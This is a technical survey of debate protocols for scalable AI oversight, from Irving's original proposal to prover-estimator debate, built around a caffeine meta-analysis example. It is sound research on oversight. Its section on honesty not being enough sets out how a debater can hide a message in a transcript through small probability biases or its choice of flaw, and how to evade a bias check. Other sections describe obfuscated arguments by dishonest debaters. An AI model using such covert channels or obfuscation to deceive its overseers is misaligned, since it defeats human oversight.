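Imitative generalisation may need many human judgements to train its imitators. In debate, a second model looks for mistakes in the first one's work, and a person judges only a point on which the two disagree. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, each model states an answer and then defends it in short statements to a human judge. If the question is where to go on holiday, one model might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears this one line of argument instead of every argument about both places. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which has to be tested in each setting.

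A debate can be short even when the full argument is long. Suppose one model claims that 6,200 of the 10,000 caffeine studies are sound. It states how many are sound in each half of the pile, and its opponent picks the half with the false number. The first model splits that half in turn, and after at most 14 splits a single study remains for the expert to judge. Irving and colleagues use the same idea to count prime numbers and to check long simulations. They prove that, with perfect play and a judge who runs in polynomial time, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

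"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with a neural network as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which saw nothing else. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the truthful one won 88.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance.

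### One model writes and the other points

The PSPACE result sets no limit on the honest debater's computing power, so winning might require an honest model to run a search too long for any real system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed "doubly-efficient" protocols, in which the honest debater and the verifier need only modest computation, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation.

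The question under debate is the outcome of a program, meaning a list of instructions, some of which call for an expert's verdict. The caffeine researcher's plan is such a program. It takes T steps, and the debate goes as follows:

1. The first model claims that the program's answer is yes. It writes a transcript of all T steps, with a predicted verdict wherever the program calls for one.
2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier steps that this one depends on.
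3. The verifier looks only at those steps. If the disputed step is a calculation, a computer repeats it. If it is a predicted verdict, the expert answers that one question.
4. If the step is right, the first model wins. Otherwise the opponent wins.

Formally, cross-examination lets each party question separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate with each other, and lets the verifier read selected parts of the transcript. With language models, a separate copy can be the same model with the earlier debate removed from its context.

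One human judgement is enough if the expert is always right and always gives the same answer to the same question. To prove this, let a₁, …, a_T be the steps that the first model wrote and y₁, …, y_T the steps of a correct run.

- If the correct answer is yes, an honest first model writes the correct run. Every step then passes the check, so the opponent loses whichever one it names.
- If the correct answer is no, the first model's final step is wrong. Let t be the first step at which a_t differs from y_t. Everything that step t depends on is correct, so a_t does not follow from it. An honest opponent can find t by running the program itself and comparing the results. The check then fails, and the opponent wins.

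In both cases the honest model always wins, and the verifier asks the expert at most one question. The opponent has to name the step where the error arose, because the verifier checks a step only against what the first model wrote earlier. Suppose the first model wrongly includes study 4,127 and then correctly averages the included studies. The average is wrong, but an opponent that names the averaging step loses because the arithmetic is right.

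Each honest debater runs the program once, which takes on the order of T log T operations. Doubling the number of studies roughly doubles the models' work, but the expert still answers at most one question. The first model can write the plan for the researcher and justify it step by step, and the opponent can then challenge a step in either the justification or the execution.

The theorem requires that a person could in principle have checked the whole transcript step by step. It does not cover an argument whose error neither debater can locate. It also requires the honest model to make no mistakes. If the correct answer is yes but the transcript contains one wrong verdict, the opponent can name that verdict and win, even if correcting it would not change the conclusion. A model that predicts the expert with 99.99 per cent accuracy gets all 10,000 verdicts right only 37 per cent of the time,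 if its errors are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debaters with approximately correct predictions would be enough.

### When experts give different answers

Experts often disagree about borderline studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also treat each answer as a random draw, as if the verifier asked a randomly chosen expert each time. The program's answer is then random too, and the debate has to decide whether it is yes with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. The models write the transcript together:

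1. At each step, the first model states the probability p̂ that the next entry is yes. For a verdict, this is the share of experts who would say yes.
2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.3.
3. If the result is at most p̂, the entry is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. The opponent may stop the debate if it thinks p̂ is wrong. The verifier then puts the same question to many experts and compares the share of yes answers with p̂. If they are close enough, the first model wins, and otherwise the opponent wins.
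5. If the opponent never stops the debate, the last entry is the answer.

The random numbers prevent either model from choosing the entries. If the first model could choose, it could state an accurate probability of 3/4 at every step and still write whichever entry favoured its case. The sum is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if at least one of the two numbers is and neither side sees the other's number before choosing its own. Cross-examination ensures the second condition because each number comes from a separate copy of the debater.

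Checking a single step is enough only if small errors in many steps can't add up to a large error in the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the program M to be K-Lipschitz. If O stands for the real experts and O′ for any other random judge, then

|Pr[M with O says yes] − Pr[M with O′ says yes]| < K · max |Pr[O(z) = yes] − Pr[O′(z) = yes]|,

where the maximum is over all questions z. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics to show what this means. The average of 10,000 verdicts hardly changes if each probability shifts by a hundredth of a percentage point, so K is about 1. Whether the number of yes verdicts is odd or even can change with a single verdict, so K can be as large as 10,000.

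The number of human judgements needed after a challenge is on the order of K², however long the program is. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and takes 192·d²·ln 100 samples. For K = 1, this is about 20 million human judgements, all on the same question. The verifier needs so many because it must detect errors in p̂ of a fraction of a percentage point.

Even then, an honest first model is guaranteed only at least a 3/5 chance of winning when the answer is yes, and a dishonest one can have up to a 2/5 chance of winning when the answer is no. Raising the confidence to 95 per cent requires taking the majority result of about 65 debates.

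The constants are loose, and Hoeffding's inequality would reduce the 20 million to about 3.3 million. But for 10,000 studies, the researcher would need fewer judgements without debate. She could run the whole plan 25 times with real experts and take the majority answer, which would give her 95 per cent confidence after 250,000 judgements. The theorem becomes useful for much longer programs, because the number of judgements it requires doesn't grow with T. The saving also requires K to be well below √T.

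### The claim that all 10,000 marks are right

If the expert always answers correctly, debate can settle a much stronger claim about the learned rule than a random audit can. Suppose the first model claims that all 10,000 marks are right. An audit takes 9,500 judgements to establish this with 95 per cent confidence. In a debate, the expert judges only the study the opponent names, say study 4,127, and her verdict decides the winner. She makes no judgements if the opponent finds no study to name.

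Debate can also settle the exact number of wrong marks. In its transcript, the first model predicts the expert verdict for every study, compares each prediction with the mark and keeps a running total of wrong marks. The opponent challenges one entry, so the debate again needs at most one human judgement. Estimating the error rate to within a percentage point using Hoeffding's inequality took about 18,450 judgements.

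These savings are possible because the opponent searches for exceptions, as the oracle does in an equivalence query. To be sure of finding one, the opponent has to predict the expert's verdict on all 10,000 studies and be right wherever the first model is wrong. The check therefore relies on a model's predictions, and the researcher wanted a check because she did not trust such predictions.

A false claim is most likely to survive if both models have learned the same false rule. Suppose they were trained on the same data and both mark short papers as flawed. The opponent won't dispute the first model's marks on short papers, so the false claim stands. An opponent that missed each of 100 wrong marks independently with probability one half would almost certainly find at least one, but it may miss all 100 if they have the same cause. Chen and colleagues point out that debate assumes two equally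 able models, one of which is truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. A single prover is not enough in general, because the main theorems about single-prover proofs fail when a computation consults a black box.

The researcher can test the opponent before relying on it. She could take studies that the expert has already judged, change one mark at a time and see whether the opponent finds the change. If it finds 299 out of 299 randomly chosen changes, she can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of changes of this kind. But a mark she changed herself may be easier to spot than one that a model got wrong because of a plausible false rule. She can also let the opponent name more than one study. If it lists 200 suspicious marks, the expert can check them all with 200 judgements, so the opponent can still be useful even if many of those marks turn out to be correct.

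For a claim about every study that anyone could write, the first model cannot produce a transcript, but it doesn't need one. It states its rule, and the opponent tries to present one study on which the rule fails. One judgement would still decide the dispute, but the opponent would have to search an unlimited number of possible studies, so its failure to find an exception would be much weaker evidence that none exists.

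Disagreement among experts makes the claim about all 10,000 marks almost impossible to check with the probabilistic protocol. If each expert verdict matches the model's mark with probability 99.999 per cent, all 10,000 match about 90 per cent of the time, but at 99.99 per cent this falls to 37 per cent. K is therefore about 10,000, and a single challenge would take about 2,000 trillion judgements.

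The researcher can avoid this by defining the correct mark as the one that most experts would give. The correct answers are then fixed, and a challenge only has to establish what most experts think about one study. If at least 70 per cent of experts agree on every study, the majority of 17 randomly chosen experts is right about 96 per cent of the time. More experts are needed for the same accuracy when opinion is more evenly split.

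### Counting the bits that the verifier reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure of the verifier's work, called debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no function f, this is written DQC(f) and is the smallest number of bits, from the input or the transcript, that a verifier has to read to reach the correct answer, whichever debater lies. The debate can be any length, and both debaters have unlimited computing power.

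Suppose the input has one bit for each of the 10,000 studies, which is 1 if the model's mark is right and 0 if it is wrong. The function f is 1 if all the bits are 1. The opponent writes down the number of a study in 14 bits. The verifier reads this number and then the bit for that study, so 15 bits are enough.

Any protocol for this function requires the verifier to read at least 14 bits. A verifier who reads ℓ bits can choose each position based on the bits already read. There is one possible position for the first bit, at most two for the second, four for the third and so on, for a total of at most 2^ℓ − 1. If the bit for study 4,127 were not among them, the verifier would reach the same answer whether or not that mark was right. So if f depends on all n bits of its input, 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, and therefore DQC(f) > log n, with logarithms to base 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show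 that choosing positions at random hardly helps, because a verifier who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

The upper bound applies to any function that a circuit of two-input logic gates can compute. Call the debater who argues for the answer 0 Alice and the other one Bob:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. If Alice has written 1 for the final output, he can name the final gate, because she has contradicted her own claim.
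3. The verifier reads the number of the gate, which takes log(size) bits, where size is the number of gates.
4. It reads the output that Alice wrote for that gate, which takes one bit, and the gate's two inputs, which take two more.
5. It checks whether the output follows from the inputs.

If the correct answer is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has no error to name. If the correct answer is 1, Alice must either write 1 for the final output or get at least one gate wrong given its inputs, and Bob can name it. This argument, the same as for the transcript of a program, proves that DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3. A circuit of 2^20 gates, just over a million, takes 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the circuit's size adds only the one extra bit needed to number the gates.

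Brown-Cohen and colleagues also determine exactly which functions a verifier can decide with on the order of log n bits. They are the functions in PSPACE/poly, the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial amount of advice, which may depend on the length of the input but not on its content. The proof has two parts:

- Every problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate of polynomial length with a verifier of polynomial size. This verifier may have to read a lot, but Alice can write out its calculation gate by gate and let Bob challenge one gate. The verifier then reads only the logarithm of a polynomial, which is on the order of log n.
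- Conversely, a verifier who reads a·log n bits can only ever look at about n^a positions. The debaters can skip every round that it never looks at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list which position the verifier reads next after each sequence of answers, and this table serves as the advice.

According to the paper's conclusion, an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the lower bound for a function that depends on every bit. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, and a circuit with a trillion gates would take 43 queries. Proving that a particular problem needs more than the minimum may be very hard. A lower bound of log n + 6 queries for a problem in NP would imply that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best proven lower bound for a specific problem in NP is about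 5n gates.

### Bits read and judgements made

A debate with a consistent expert needs at most one human judgement however long the transcript is, while the number of bits read grows with the logarithm of the transcript's length. The number of judgements doesn't grow with the bits because most of them only identify the disputed step. In the debate about 10,000 marks, a computer can read the 14-bit number that identifies the study, and the expert then judges that study. The protocol with a transcript has the same logarithm, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues count it in the verifier's running time, which is on the order of l·log T for questions of length l.

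Of the 23 bits for a circuit of 2^20 gates, 20 give the gate's number, one is a value that Alice wrote, and only the last two can come from the input. If every input bit were an expert's verdict, the debate would therefore need at most two human judgements, not 23. Those two could take far longer than reading the other 21 bits, since the expert may have to study a long paper to produce each one.

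Debate query complexity also assumes a fixed function that everyone knows, whereas the protocol with a human oracle lets the program consult the expert as it runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list how such consultations would change the total number of queries as an open problem.

### What a truthful debater can still choose

All these results concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that a debater can win with accurate statements and still use the transcript to convey something else. In its example, two models debate whether a bridge is unsafe. The model arguing that the bridge is unsafe can prove its case with evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

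The analysis of the protocol uses probabilities, and the first model's statements have to be accurate only to within a tolerance. Suppose the model uses these statements to convey a hidden bit. At every step, it takes its honest estimate of the probability and adds a small amount Δ if the bit is 1 or subtracts Δ if it is 0. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), the model's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the program answers yes. For K = 1, this allows a bias of up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

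A reader learns almost nothing about the hidden bit from a single entry, but the evidence adds up over the transcript. Holland and colleagues prove that the information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the reader is nearly certain of the bit. They assume that every entry has a probability between 1 and 99 per cent, since a bias has little effect on steps where experts are almost unanimous. With a bias of 1/2,400 and evenly divided experts, a reader gets only about 0.005 bits from a transcript of 10,000 verdicts, and a clear message would take millions. Programs with that many steps are also the ones for which the probabilistic protocol saves judgements.

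The message can arrive much faster if the opponent stops the debate, because the verifier then sees the exact disputed probability. An honest estimate from 1,000 simulated experts is a multiple of 0.001. If the model reports 0.7504 instead of 0.75, a reader who knows the method can infer the hidden bit from that number alone.

A debater with several correct moves has a similar choice even when the expert is perfectly consistent. Holland and colleagues illustrate this with a search problem that has several correct answers, where the one the program returns reveals something about the input. In the caffeine debate, an opponent that has found 100 wrong marks can win by naming any of them. Its choice can convey up to 6.6 bits without changing the verdict or the number of human judgements.

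These results don't weaken the verdict as evidence about the learned rule. They matter if the researcher also uses the transcript, for example by reading it for insight into the studies or giving it to another model. The guarantee that the verdict is correct doesn't limit what she or the other model might pick up from the transcript.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average bias over the last W steps as well as the error in a single step. This reveals a constant bias of 1/(d√W) or more. When an unbiased model is right, it still wins the debate at least 3/5 of the time, while a model with such a bias wins at most once in 150 debates.

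The new check greatly increases the number of human judgements, because the verifier has to sample experts' answers at all W steps. For K = 1, detecting a bias of 1/2,400 takes a window of 256 steps and about 11 billion judgements, compared with 20 million for a challenge to one step. The check also works only against a bias in one direction. A model could alternate between adding and subtracting Δ, in an order that depended on the hidden bit. Its average bias would then be near zero, but a reader who knew the order could still recover the bit.

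## Prover-estimator debate, for steps that no human can judge directly

Debate with cross-examination needs at most one human judgement, but the first model has to write its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Suppose the caffeine researcher asks whether the data in study 4,127 are genuine. A model trained on many thousands of studies may have learned to recognise invented data by combining many faint signs. An expert can't confirm its answer with one judgement, and an argument that she could check step by step might be far too long for any model to write.

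### A second oracle

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* represents this situation with two oracles that each answer yes, no or "don't know". H stands for the human judge and D for the heuristics both debaters have learned. D can answer every question that H can, and many that H can't. The model also assumes that a program consulting only H could reproduce D's answer to any question z in on the order of c(|z|) steps, where |z| is the length of z and c(|z|) may be large.

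Suppose a model's argument has t steps, each step consults D on a question of length t, and c(t) = t. Written out for a human, the argument has t² steps. In a recursive debate, the models write only a small part of it:

1. The first model writes the t steps of its own argument, with D's answers.
2. The opponent names one answer that it says is wrong.
3. The first model writes out the t human-judgeable steps behind that answer and no others.
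4. The opponent names one of these steps, and the expert judges it.

If t is 1,000, the first model writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. The reduction is larger if the heuristics form several layers and the models can explain each layer in terms of the one below. With k layers, the first model writes k·t steps instead of t^k, and the expert still makes only one judgement. Three layers therefore take 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

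### Errors that neither debater can find

The opponent has to identify the wrong answer. But the first model can base its argument on questions that even D can't answer, and make up the answers. If one of 1,000 answers is wrong and neither model can identify it, an opponent that picks at random finds it once in 1,000 debates. To be sure of finding it, the models would have to expand all 1,000 answers, which takes a million steps again.

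This is an obfuscated argument. For example, a fast test can show that the product of two large secret primes is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest model can claim that the product is prime, divide the smaller numbers into 1,000 intervals and state that no interval contains a factor. Both models can use the test to show that the claim is false, but at most two of the intervals contain a factor and neither model can identify which.

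One possible repair is to let the opponent pose a test problem whose answer it already has. The opponent multiplies two primes of its choosing and asks a separate copy of the first model, which hasn't seen the debate, about the factors of the product. If the copy answers as if it had the factors, the opponent can prove it wrong. If the copy answers that it doesn't have them, this casts doubt on the answers in the debate. The test works only if the opponent can create solved problems that look just like the real ones. This is infeasible for some problems, such as the hash puzzles that computers solve to mine cryptocurrency.

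### The debates of 2020

Obfuscation was known to be possible in theory before Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that it kept occurring in practice. In 2020 they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They changed the rules to stop several other tricks, including evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

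Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can do this. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if their answer is wrong, argues for it, and then treats it as established. After many such steps, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion. The debater doesn't know which assumptions are false, so the opponent can't find out from the debater.

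Honest and dishonest arguments look much the same to a judge. In both, one debater calls the argument reliable and the other says it contains an error somewhere. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. One honest argument had about 30 claims, with less than half of it written out. The two debaters' probabilities for any single final claim differed by at most about four percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side.

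The debates show that people can construct such arguments in ordinary language, and Barnes and Christiano did so for every physics question they studied. The debates don't show how often a model trained to debate would do the same. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when random checks would find a flaw if it were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

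### Estimating instead of searching

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the opponent to find the error. One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
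2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the question into q subclaims. A fixed rule, the aggregator, derives the answer to the question from the answers to the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination from these probabilities and applies the aggregator. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
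5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the models repeat steps 2 to 4 on it until they have made d splits.
6. The prover says in which direction the estimator's probability for the last subclaim is wrong, and the expert judges that subclaim.

If k is the number of splits still to come after the current one, plus one, the reward in each round is

ρ^(−k) · s · (v − p),

where p is the estimator's earlier probability and v is 1 if the new result is yes and 0 if it is no. The prover's statement s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round k is 0 and v is the expert's answer. The stakes therefore grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next. The prover also gets ρ^(−(d+1)) at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its own answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

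Each debate takes one human judgement, in the last round. This assumes that everyone accepts the aggregator. If a person has to confirm that each set of subclaims settles the claim above it, that adds d judgements.

### Stability

The number ρ measures how strongly an argument depends on its individual parts. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the aggregator's answer is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, no matter how the errors are correlated.

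| How the subclaims support the claim | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|
| At least two of three must be true, and all three are | 1.5 |
| Most must be true, and two thirds of a large number are | 4 |
| Most of 99 must be true, and 50 are | 50 |
| All q must be true, and all are | q |

In the last row, an estimator could assign a probability of 1/q to each of the q subclaims being the only false one. It would then be off by only 1/q on each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion.

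The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three new co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### Nine checks on one study

To support the claim that the data in study 4,127 are genuine, the prover makes three subclaims, about the distribution of exam scores, the pattern of dropouts and the agreement with the trial's registration record. It can support each subclaim with three checks that an expert can judge. At both levels, a claim counts as true if at least two of the three statements below it are true. The researcher sets ρ = 2, so the rewards are at most 1/8 at the start, 1/4 after the first split, 1/2 after the second and 1 for the expert's judgement.

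Suppose the data are genuine and all the statements are true, but the estimator gives the claim a probability of only 10 per cent. To stay consistent, it says that there is a 90 per cent chance that exactly two of the three subclaims are false. Each subclaim then has a 40 per cent chance of being true. The prover picks one and splits it, and the estimator uses the same trick to give each check a 60 per cent chance. The expert then judges a check to be true, and the prover gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The estimator loses less if it stops lying sooner, and least if it never lies:

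| When the estimator starts to tell the truth | Prover's average payoff |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.125 |
| After the first split | 0.2375 |
| After the second split | 0.3125 |
| Never | 0.4125 |

Now suppose the data are invented and the prover claims that they are genuine. Two of the three subclaims are false. Each false subclaim rests on two false checks and one true check, while the true subclaim rests on three true checks. Neither model can identify which subclaims or checks are false. In a simple recursive debate, an opponent that picked at random would reach a false check only four times in nine, so the prover would win more often than not.

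In the new protocol, the estimator can give the claim a probability of zero, each subclaim one third and each check five ninths. These probabilities match the actual shares of true statements, so the prover can't tell whether any single estimate is too high or too low, and its average payoff is zero. The prover would have earned 0.125 by admitting that the data were invented.

### What the theorem guarantees

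The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if the prover knows the correct answer to the question and to every subclaim it uses, and its splits are ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy of the prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff over all questions to at most Pr[prover is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

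Stability matters only for completeness. A prover with an unstable argument may lose even if its answer is correct, but instability doesn't help it defend a false answer.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The outcome of one debate is partly random, so one judgement doesn't settle a disputed answer, although it does when the models can write out the full transcript. Under the theorem's conditions, if the prover commits first and the estimator then finds its best reply, the prover is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, where η = ε/ρ^(d+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

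They estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates, with one judgement each, before the rewards carry a useful signal. With ten levels of two-out-of-three arguments in which every statement is true, ρ^d is about 58. An opponent that picked subclaims at random would need about 3^10 = 59,049 debates to hit a single flaw.

Developers can also use the prover's average payoff to check whether training has worked, but this may take many more judgements. In the example with nine checks, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 155,000 debates are enough to measure the payoff to within a tenth of 0.125 at 95 per cent confidence. The measured payoff is informative only if the estimator plays well.

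### The estimator's computing cost

The estimator needs a circuit of size on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult the prover's own strategy. Because the estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers, the cost grows exponentially with q. Going from three subclaims per split to nine multiplies it by about 786,000.

The permitted error η also has to be well below the honest payoff. For the nine checks, setting η to 5 per cent of 0.125 and the unstated constant to one gives about 157 million times n, which is far too large for a tree that an expert could check with nine judgements. Since 1/η² grows like ρ^(2d), the formula gives a smaller number than expanding the whole tree only for deep trees in which ρ is less than the square root of q. But the formula is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might need much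 less.

The proof builds this estimator by repeated correction, starting with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. Whenever the prover can tell the estimator's random draws from the true answers, a correction shifts the probabilities slightly to remove that advantage. After on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections, the prover has no such advantage above δ and can gain at most 2δ per round on average.

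Nobody can carry out these corrections in practice, because they require the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and training would have to find it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as an open problem whether natural assumptions would allow a fast construction of such an estimator.

### Arguments that fall outside the theorem

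Most real arguments probably contain at least one unstable step. AISI gives the example of a model that first spells out what a question means and then presents several pieces of evidence. If it misreads the question, all the evidence is irrelevant. For the caffeine researcher, the unstable step might be deciding what counts as "genuine" when a study's authors have removed some outliers. The theorem assumes that everyone, including the estimator, knows which steps are unstable, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

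Barnes raised a similar objection when *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the first version. She praised the technical work but thought it didn't solve the examples that had exposed the problem, because the honest arguments in them were long and needed every step to be right. The corrected definition changes little here. It allows an argument that needs all q parts, but then ρ = q and the protocol saves nothing over checking the whole tree.

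The prover needs only one stable argument for each correct answer, so the method depends on how often such an argument exists. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in 2020 might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. She also mentioned a model that has learned to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translation, a case where a stable argument may not exist. No experiment has measured how common such cases are. Irving said in the same discussion that most later debate experiments were too weak to detect obfuscation.

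Independent evidence is the most natural source of stability. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that, under the first version's definition of stability, enough independent evidence for the basic claims always makes a stable argument possible. Suppose three statistical tests for invented data each give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if all three rely on the same faulty table.

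In the corrected protocol, this problem lies in the aggregator. "This test finds nothing suspicious" can be true of all three tests even when the data are invented, so the rule "believe the majority" can produce a false answer from true subclaims. Someone has to judge whether the tests are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can do this reliably even for three pieces of evidence.

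The estimator must also know at least as much as the prover. When a commenter asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the theorem assumes both models share the same heuristics, and that a stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator couldn't defend against. Using two copies of one model makes their knowledge similar, but the theorem still gives the estimator more computation than the prover.

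### Picking subclaims by their influence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a calculation. The smallest ρ for a split equals its fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many input bits an algorithm has to read. The calculation gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. In a two-out-of-three argument with three true subclaims, any two errors reverse the conclusion, so each subclaim gets a weight of 1/2 and the total is 1.5.

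In their protocol, the opponent uses these weights to decide where to look:

1. The prover splits its claim and states an answer to every subclaim. If these answers don't support the claim, it loses.
2. The opponent computes the smallest total weight. If this exceeds ρ, the prover loses because its argument is too fragile.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the models continue with that one.
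4. After d splits, the expert judges the last subclaim. The prover wins if she agrees with its answer.

If the prover's claim is false, correcting its wrong answers would reverse the conclusion. Those answers therefore have a combined weight of at least 1, while the total for all answers is at most ρ, so the opponent picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same argument applies at every level, so the prover loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Obfuscation doesn't help the prover, because the opponent doesn't need to know which answers are wrong.

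The number of judgements then follows from the zero-failure test, with 1/ρ^d in place of the error rate. Ruling out a false claim with failure probability δ takes about ρ^d·ln(1/δ) debates, with one judgement each. Suppose the prover claims that most of the 10,000 studies are sound and marks 6,200 of them as sound. If the claim is false, at least 1,200 of those marks are wrong, so ρ is about 5.2 and 14 judgements give 95 per cent confidence. If the prover marks only 5,001 as sound, one wrong mark would reverse the conclusion, and the expert would have to judge nearly all 5,001.

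For ten levels of two-out-of-three arguments with every statement claimed to be true, 172 judgements are enough for the random method. Proving the claim with certainty would take 1,024, because each claim needs two of its subclaims proved, which doubles the number of judgements at every level. But in the tree with nine checks, certainty takes only four judgements and the random method takes six.

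An honest prover always wins if all its answers are correct, but small mistakes can make it lose. If 1 per cent of its answers at the lowest level of the ten-level tree are wrong, it wins all 172 debates only 18 per cent of the time. The researcher could allow some losses, but a false claim might produce wrong answers in as few as 1.7 per cent of debates. Distinguishing that rate from the honest prover's 1 per cent would take about 2,700 judgements by the normal approximation.

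Li and colleagues improve on the earlier protocol in two ways. Their guarantee holds for every individual question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Their protocol doesn't cover a wider range of questions, because the prover still needs a stable argument.

They also prove that the number of human judgements can't fall much further. If every split in a tree of depth d has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and no two lowest-level questions are the same, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε must query the human judge at least (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d times. At 95 per cent confidence, this is 52 queries for the ten-level tree, compared with the 172 judgements that the protocol uses. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole tree in advance. It applies to any method that treats the judge as a black box, and Li and colleagues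 doubt that any method could avoid doing so, since it would have to read the "code" behind human judgement.

The bound counts the opponent's queries together with the judge's, so it doesn't give a separate limit on human judgements. An opponent that can predict the expert's verdicts could run the repeated debates against a copy of the prover and show the expert only an answer it predicts she will reject. One human judgement would then be enough, but the researcher would again be relying on a model's predictions to find the error.

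## Checking a single model without an opponent

Debate can fail if the second model shares the first one's false rules or is too weak to find its mistakes. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any available model can be trusted. The alternative is to question one model alone and have the expert check some of its answers. This often takes a few hundred judgements instead of one, but the guarantee no longer depends on an opponent's predictions.

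### Proofs that hold for every oracle

Two of the best-known theorems in computational complexity concern a single untrusted prover. The first, IP = PSPACE, is that such a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. The second, the PCP theorem, is that anyone with a solution checkable in polynomial time can encode it so that reading just three randomly chosen bits is a meaningful check. If these theorems covered the meta-analysis, the researcher could verify it with hardly any human judgements.

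The two theorems don't cover this case because they don't relativise. A proof system relativises if its guarantees hold for computations that may consult a black box, called an oracle, whatever function the oracle computes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false for such computations. The researcher needs a proof system that relativises because she has no formula for her expert's verdicts. UK AISI's alignment team considers this property essential for any interactive proof meant for AI safety.

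The usual proofs of both theorems rewrite the computation as polynomials, so that "x and y" becomes x·y and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also accept other numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a single wrong step changes the values almost everywhere, and the verifier can detect it by checking a random point. Nobody can rewrite the expert's verdicts in this way, because she can judge study 4,127 and study 4,128 but nothing between them.

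### One wrong verdict among 10,000

Suppose the model claims that all 10,000 studies are sound. The researcher may question it for as long as she likes. If the claim is true, an honest model convinces her.

Suppose that one study, chosen at random, is flawed. A dishonest model can give exactly the answers that an honest model would have given if that study were sound. The conversation then gives the researcher no clue about which study is flawed, so she needs 9,500 judgements for 95 per cent confidence, as in a random audit. A cleverer protocol can't reduce this number, because the dishonest model can answer any question in this way.

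The opposite claim, that at least one study is flawed, takes only one human judgement to check, because the model itself can identify a flawed study, as an opponent would in a debate.

The problem extends beyond this example. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no relativising interactive proof can handle every computation efficiently. The obstacle is a computation that consults the oracle many times and whose output depends on every answer being right.

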